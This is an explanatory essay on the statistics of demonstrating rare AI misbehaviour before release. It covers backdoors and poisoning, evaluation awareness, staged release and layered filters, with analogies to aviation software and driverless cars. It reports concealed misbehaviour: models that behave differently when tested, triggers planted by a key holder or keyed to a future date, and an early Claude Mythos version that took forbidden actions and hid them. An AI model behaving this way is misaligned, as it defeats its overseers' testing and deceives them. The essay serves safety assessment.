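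A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that testing can't find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves this for classifiers using digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a check to the model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. A tester who found a triggering input without the key would have forged a signature, so if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test that only queries the model can find one. If one random string in 2^128 passes the check, a trillion random tests would have about a 3 in 10^27 chance of triggering the backdoor.

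The rule of three still holds in this case, and a million clean tests correctly show that ordinary users will hardly ever trigger the misbehaviour. But the holder of the key can trigger it every time, so the average rate does not measure the risk from that person.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some training methods that rely on random features, a trainer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. These methods are much simpler than those used to train large language models.

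Attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the backdoor. The attack works only if the training procedure learns the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, and both stayed at chance when it depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

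Kaneko's proof doesn't help a tester who has never seen the trigger, because the tester needs examples of it. Kaneko also says the results concern reconstructing a trigger, not detecting whether one exists.

These theorems don't establish how often ordinary training produces hidden triggers that nobody planted. Kaneko's reasoning suggests that a cryptographic trigger is unlikely to arise by accident, since training would have to learn a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples. But a test can also miss a trigger that isn't cryptographic. Hilton imagines a model that misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032. That rule is simple, but today's inputs don't satisfy it.

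Ordinary training can lead a model to represent test prompts and real conversations differently, which it would need to do in order to behave differently in tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the activations of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The version that had not yet been trained as an assistant already separated the two kinds of prompt to some degree, and the first stage of assistant training sharpened the separation. The difference the model represents could be as simple as a difference in style, and the finding doesn't show that the model misbehaves on either kind of prompt.

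### How use changes after release

Even a model with no awareness of being tested and no hidden trigger will meet inputs after release that the tester could not have sampled. Williams and colleagues list several sources of such inputs: new applications, world events, seasonal changes in use and new connections to other companies' tools. A change in privacy rules can also alter which conversations a developer may replay. Williams and colleagues warn that their results on successive GPT-5 models aren't evidence that forecasts will stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. Oversampling risky conversations wouldn't solve this if none of the old conversations lets the model use its new abilities.

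Suppose a model fails once in a million conversations when it doesn't use a newly connected payment tool, but once in 1,000 when it does. If 0.1% of conversations use the tool at launch, the overall failure rate is about 2 in a million. If 2% use it three months later, the rate is about 21 in a million, although neither the model nor the tool has changed.

Longer tasks have a similar effect. A test that stops an agent after 50 steps gives no data on step 500, when the agent is working with files it created and mistakes it made earlier. If a tenth of the agent's steps in real use come after step 50, then e is 10%, counted by steps. Multiplying the failure rate of the early steps by the length of the task assumes that the later steps are no riskier.

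Users also adapt to the model. Suppose a certain wording makes the model misbehave half the time, and one query in 10 million uses it before release. A million tests will probably miss it, and the resulting bound of 3 failures per million queries will be correct. If someone publishes the wording and its use rises to one query in 10,000, it alone will cause 50 failures per million queries, about 17 times the bound. Blocking the wording may not be enough. Kaneko argues that a defender has to recover the rule behind a trigger, because an attacker who knows the rule can write a new input for each one the defender blocks.

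### Matching the inputs and looking inside the model

Developers can make test inputs so similar to real ones that the model has no basis for behaving differently. They can also look in the model's activations for awareness that it is being tested.

There is good evidence that matching tests to deployment makes them harder for models to recognise as tests. OpenAI's results support this, as does *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. The models were close to chance at telling test runs from real use when the software around them was realistic.

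However, detection accuracy close to chance does not rule out differences in behaviour large enough to hide rare failures. Suppose a detector judges 500 real runs and 500 simulated ones and gets half of them right. Its true accuracy could still be 53%, in which case it would label simulated runs as tests 6 percentage points more often than real ones. A model with the same ability could therefore behave differently in as many as 6% of real runs. Ruling out a difference of 1 in 100,000 this way would take about 40 billion judgements. A later and more capable model may also notice clues that the detector missed.

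Matching tests to deployment is also hardest for the worst harms. Ordinary traffic contains few chances to sabotage a laboratory or help with a pathogen, so testers have to construct them, and models can more easily recognise constructed situations as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that this awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. Removing instructions that prompted models to reflect on their own situation eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

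Looking inside the model could in principle reveal awareness that the model never states, but the methods aren't reliable yet. Donnelly and colleagues used the § symbol as a record of when their model had recognised a test. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations that the model computed before writing it. They tested ten linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted the symbol reliably, although the model was relying on conspicuous cues and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

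Heidari and colleagues could tell test prompts from real conversations on average, but less reliably in single cases. The best probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open models they studied, but at 0.7 a probe would still rank three in ten pairs of a test and a real conversation in the wrong order. The best probe's scores also barely matched what the models said about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found similar disagreement across six ways of measuring awareness in open models. The results were barely correlated, so a model can look unaware on one measure and aware on another.

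## Turning an estimate into a release decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model first has to set the number of failures it will accept. Dividing that number by the deployment volume gives the highest acceptable misbehaviour rate, and the evidence has to rule out any higher rate.

### A severe harm tolerated once a year

Suppose a developer expects 100 million conversations a day, or 36.5 billion a year, and will accept one severe event a year, such as the model giving someone usable instructions for a dangerous pathogen. The rate then has to be below 1 in 36.5 billion, or about 3 in 100 billion. The developer runs a million test conversations on a random sample of recent traffic and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the rate is below about 3 in a million, which could still mean up to about 110,000 severe events a year. Showing by plain sampling that the rate is low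 enough would take about 110 billion tests without a failure, equal to three years of traffic.

Yang and colleagues measured a 1,750-fold saving from importance sampling on one prompt and a small model. Even the same saving would leave the developer a factor of 63 short, and the developer needs an average over a million prompts. Training one proposal takes as much compute as generating 46,000 plain responses, so training one for each prompt would take as much as 46 billion responses. Plain sampling would take only 2.4 times as much. One proposal could serve many similar prompts, but then the developer would need evidence that it covers the failures of all of them.

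Even measuring all million prompts exactly wouldn't lower the bound, because up to 3 in a million conversations after release could still be of a kind missing from the sample. Splitting over responses has the same limit.

Oversampling risky traffic does address the inputs. The bound of 6.2 in a billion from the earlier example would cut the gap from 110,000 to about 230, provided the new model fails in the same places as the old ones. Extrapolation gives a forecast instead of a bound. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on at most 90,000 queries, and a year of traffic here is 400,000 times as many.

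Conversations unlike anything in the test could cause enough failures to exceed the limit on their own. Even if the model failed on only 1% of them, they would have to make up less than 1 in 365 million conversations, or about two a week, for failures to stay within it.

### A mild harm tolerated 1,000 times a day

Now suppose the model sometimes presents a calculation as a web search, and the developer accepts 1,000 cases a day. The rate has to be below 1 in 100,000, which a million tests are enough to show. Four failures give a 95% upper bound of 9.2 in a million and five give 10.5, so a model passes with four or fewer. A model with a true rate of 2 in a million would pass 95% of the time. That rate is a fivefold margin below the limit, compared with nearly sixtyfold for a test that allows no failures.

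The bigger risk is that real use differs from the test. OpenAI's worst forecasts of such rates were wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the real rate were 1 in 10,000, users would see 10,000 cases on the first day. A good grader reading a random 1% of the traffic would find about 100 of them, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. The developer could then fix or withdraw the model.

### Engineers who met the gap earlier

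Aircraft designers faced a severe version of this problem when software took over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

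Extrapolation didn't help Butler and Finelli. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers had removed one bug to 0.08% after they had removed six. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these rates implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing.

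The amount of testing needed depends on how many inputs a system receives, not how many hours it runs. A flight computer that receives ten inputs a second can be allowed to fail on only about 3 in 10^15 of them. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second.

The developer's requirement of 3 in 100 billion per conversation is about 10,000 times looser than the flight computer's, and the developer can run many copies of the model at once. If a test conversation cost one cent, 110 billion would cost $1.1 billion, expensive but imaginable. It would be harder to find 110 billion different conversations typical of future use, and to judge the answers. A grader that flagged one in 1,000 harmless answers would leave people 110 million flags to read. Littlewood and Strigini describe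 this shift for software in general in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts are now about the test environment and the procedure that judges each result.

The same two researchers had earlier asked what a failure-free test implies about the next stretch of use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), they treat the failure rate λ as uncertain and update it by Bayes' theorem, which combines prior beliefs with evidence. If every value of λ is equally plausible at first, then after t₀ clean conversations its probability density is t₀e^(−λt₀). For a known λ, the chance that the next t conversations are clean is e^(−λt). Averaging over λ gives

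chance of t more clean conversations = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a million conversations without a failure, the next million therefore have an even chance of containing one. At 100 million conversations a day, the chance of no failures is 1 in 101, or about 1%, on the first day and about 1 in 36,500 over the first year.

These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. Treating all rates as equally plausible puts nearly all the initial belief on high ones. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives the square root of the formula's value, which is a 10% chance of a clean first day. Littlewood and Strigini's wider conclusion holds under both assumptions. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours from a 1,000-hour test must believe that figure almost fully before the test begins.

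*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles driverless cars must travel without a failure to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so the same test for either would need only a few million miles without one. Measuring a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles.

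In September 2026, Waymo reported that its service in five metropolitan areas had covered 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, almost RAND's figure. This doesn't prove that Waymo's cars match the human death rate, because RAND's figure assumes no deaths and an unchanged car in unchanged conditions. Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defends RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, and names the same assumption. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The evidence on common harms is much stronger, as Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

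### Adding evidence from outside the test

One objection to these calculations is that an assessor knows more than the test result. But it is hard to use that knowledge without also assuming things the assessor doesn't know. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

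Suppose the assessor is confident to a degree θ that the true rate is at most ε, a design goal stricter than the required rate p. The worst case consistent with this belief is that a good system only just meets the goal, and that a bad system's rate is just above p, where tests are least likely to expose it. After n tests without a failure,

confidence that the rate is below p ≈ θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)).

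Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's problem, with a design goal 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. However long the test, this method never supports a claim that the death rate is below the design goal.

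If the developer in the worked case starts out 90% confident that the model's misbehavior rate is 100 times lower than required, it needs about 28 billion tests instead of 110 billion. A million tests without misbehavior would raise its confidence from 90% to 90.0002%, so nearly all the assurance would come from whatever justified the 90%.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A developer's track record gives less support. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the assessor started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good models, that is 86%. The developer also couldn't know that its five earlier models had met a limit of 3 in 100 billion unless each had handled tens of billions of conversations.

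Evidence about an old model carries over to its successor only to the extent that the assessor trusts the successor to be no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate this for a car that was tested for 69 million miles and then updated. If the assessor is 99% sure that the update made the car no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles of testing. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original did, because the original's assessment started with 90% confidence that it met a strict design goal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests that don't fail independently, where the assessor also states a degree of confidence about the dependence.

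### Layers of safeguards

Developers can also add safeguards around the model. Suppose the model misbehaves at most 3 times in a million, one filter on its answers misses 1 in 1,000 of these failures, and a second misses 1 in 100. If the filters' misses are independent, failures reach users at most about 3 times in 100 billion, which is roughly what the developer needs.

Butler and Finelli criticised this multiplication in software for aircraft. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the majority answer control the aircraft. If each version independently fails on one input in a million, two fail on the same input only about 3 times in a trillion. But confirming that joint failures are so rare would take trillions of test inputs, which is the original problem again. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of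 one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Even software versions developed entirely separately don't fail independently, according to Littlewood and Strigini, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Filters have the same weakness. If 1% of the model's failures are in a language that neither filter handles, failures reach users about 3 times in 100 million, over 1,000 times the target. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but note disagreement about how much more reliable they are.

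The developer can test the filters together with fewer conversations than the whole system needs, because it can feed them only failures. If the two filters together catch all of 300,000 independent failures, their joint miss rate is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The test uses 300,000 conversations instead of 110 billion, the largest legitimate reduction in the worked case. The failures would have to come from writers or altered models, and the result holds only if they resemble the ones the released model will produce.

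Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which safety assessors could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers therefore had to add separate protection. An AI developer could similarly require a person to approve an agent's irreversible actions, so that a single failure by the model is no longer a severe event.

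Engineers still disagree about whether to state a number at all. The main standard for airliner software set no numerical limit on software errors because its writers had no trustworthy way to check one, and it relied on good practice instead. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that some practitioners they respect think assigning probabilities to design faults tempts people to delude themselves. They answer that when a calculation shows little ground for confidence before release, that result is itself useful. The case for numbers seems stronger the more fully people publish the doubts behind them.

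### Releasing in stages

After testing, a developer can release the model to a few users, then to more, and count every clean conversation as a further test. The table continues the worked example, assuming that no severe event occurs, that monitoring would catch any that did, and that each stage receives a random share of the traffic.

| Stage | Clean conversations so far | 95% upper bound, about one in | Severe events a year still compatible |
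|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 1 million | 330,000 | 110,000 |
| 1% of traffic for a week | 8 million | 2.7 million | 14,000 |
| 10% of traffic for two weeks | 148 million | 49 million | 740 |
| All traffic for a month | 3.1 billion | 1 billion | 35 |
| All traffic for a year | 36.6 billion | 12 billion | 3 |
| All traffic for three years | 110 billion | 37 billion | 1 |

The developer would probably have replaced the model long before the last row. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 within eight months.

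Staged release also finds failures by letting them happen. If a stage is large enough to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure at a given rate, it will cause three on average at that rate, or about one if the developer stops at the first. That is acceptable if the failure is a fabricated web search, but not if it is help making a pathogen. A stage can also end before a harm appears, as when an agent plants a flaw in a program and an attacker uses it a year later. An early group of employees or invited customers may include no malicious users, and a stage can't reveal misbehavior whose trigger comes after it ends, such as a future date.

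For harms that a release stage can reveal, the size of the stage determines how fast the developer has to respond. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million conversations and the full release would handle 100 million conversations a day. The fault then causes one failure a day at 1% of traffic and 100 a day at full volume. If noticing the fault and withdrawing the model takes two days, there will be two failures in the small stage or 200 in the full release. Monitoring only a sample of the traffic adds to the delay. A grader that reads 1% of conversations will, on average, see its first failure only after about 100 have occurred.

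Release stages are safer when someone can stop a failure before it does harm. Developers of driverless cars first test with a trained operator who can take the wheel. In a new city, Waymo then carries employees, followed by riders from a waiting list, before it opens to everyone. In Houston, the waiting-list stage lasted from February to August 2026, and more than 100,000 people rode during it. An AI developer can similarly have people check an agent's proposed actions before they take effect, though the stage then shows how the model behaves under supervision.

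### What system cards report

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, have begun to include rates of misbehaviour, but they often don't explain what those rates imply for use. OpenAI has worked on forecasts, but it said in June 2026 that its system cards and launch decisions used scores on difficult prompts. A behaviour that never occurred in the 54,000 simulated coding tasks OpenAI counted for GPT-6 Astra could still occur in one task in 18,000, even if the tasks were independent.

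Anthropic reports its figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions for Mythos 5.1, and also that monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. To put an upper limit on the rate of these behaviours, a reader would need the number of completions and the share of cases the monitor catches. If there were 10 million completions and the monitor caught half of all cases, the rate could still be 6 in 10 million.

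A rate can also come from a version of the model that is never released. According to the newsletter writer kenhuangus, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took forbidden actions and tried to conceal them in a handful of cases during internal testing, fewer than 0.001% of interactions. If a handful means five, there were more than 500,000 interactions. *Section 4a*, another summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), says that the most severe incidents came before the final model's most effective training, so the figure is neither an estimate nor a bound for the released version.

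Anthropic has also forecast the effect of a safeguard. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes its estimate that hidden limits on helping with frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours. The forecast was specific enough to check against traffic data, and a forecast of misbehaviour could be too.

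### What a claim has to include

A reader can check a claim about a rare failure, or compare it with other claims, if the claim states eight things. The table lists them for the two harms in the worked case, with an imperfect grader and three failures for the mild harm.

| Item | Mild harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Presents a calculation as a web search | Gives usable instructions for a dangerous pathogen |
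| Unit | One conversation | One conversation |
| Inputs | Random sample of last month's conversations, without attachments | The same |
| Number of tests | 1 million, with 3 failures | 1 million, with no failures |
| Grader errors | At least 80% of known cases caught; a person read every flag | The same |
| Method | Plain sampling, one answer per conversation | The same |
| Upper bound | 9.7 in a million, or 970 a day (1,000 tolerated) | 3.7 in a million, or 137,000 a year (1 tolerated) |
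| Assumptions | Users, model and grader perform after release as they did in the test | The same, plus an argument for a rate 137,000 times lower |

If the 80% figure is itself a 95% lower bound, each upper bound has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%. For the mild harm, the developer can release the model on this evidence and check the rate within a day. For the severe harm, the developer must spell out the argument in the last row, for example by giving the joint miss rate of its filters and saying where the failures it tested them on came from.
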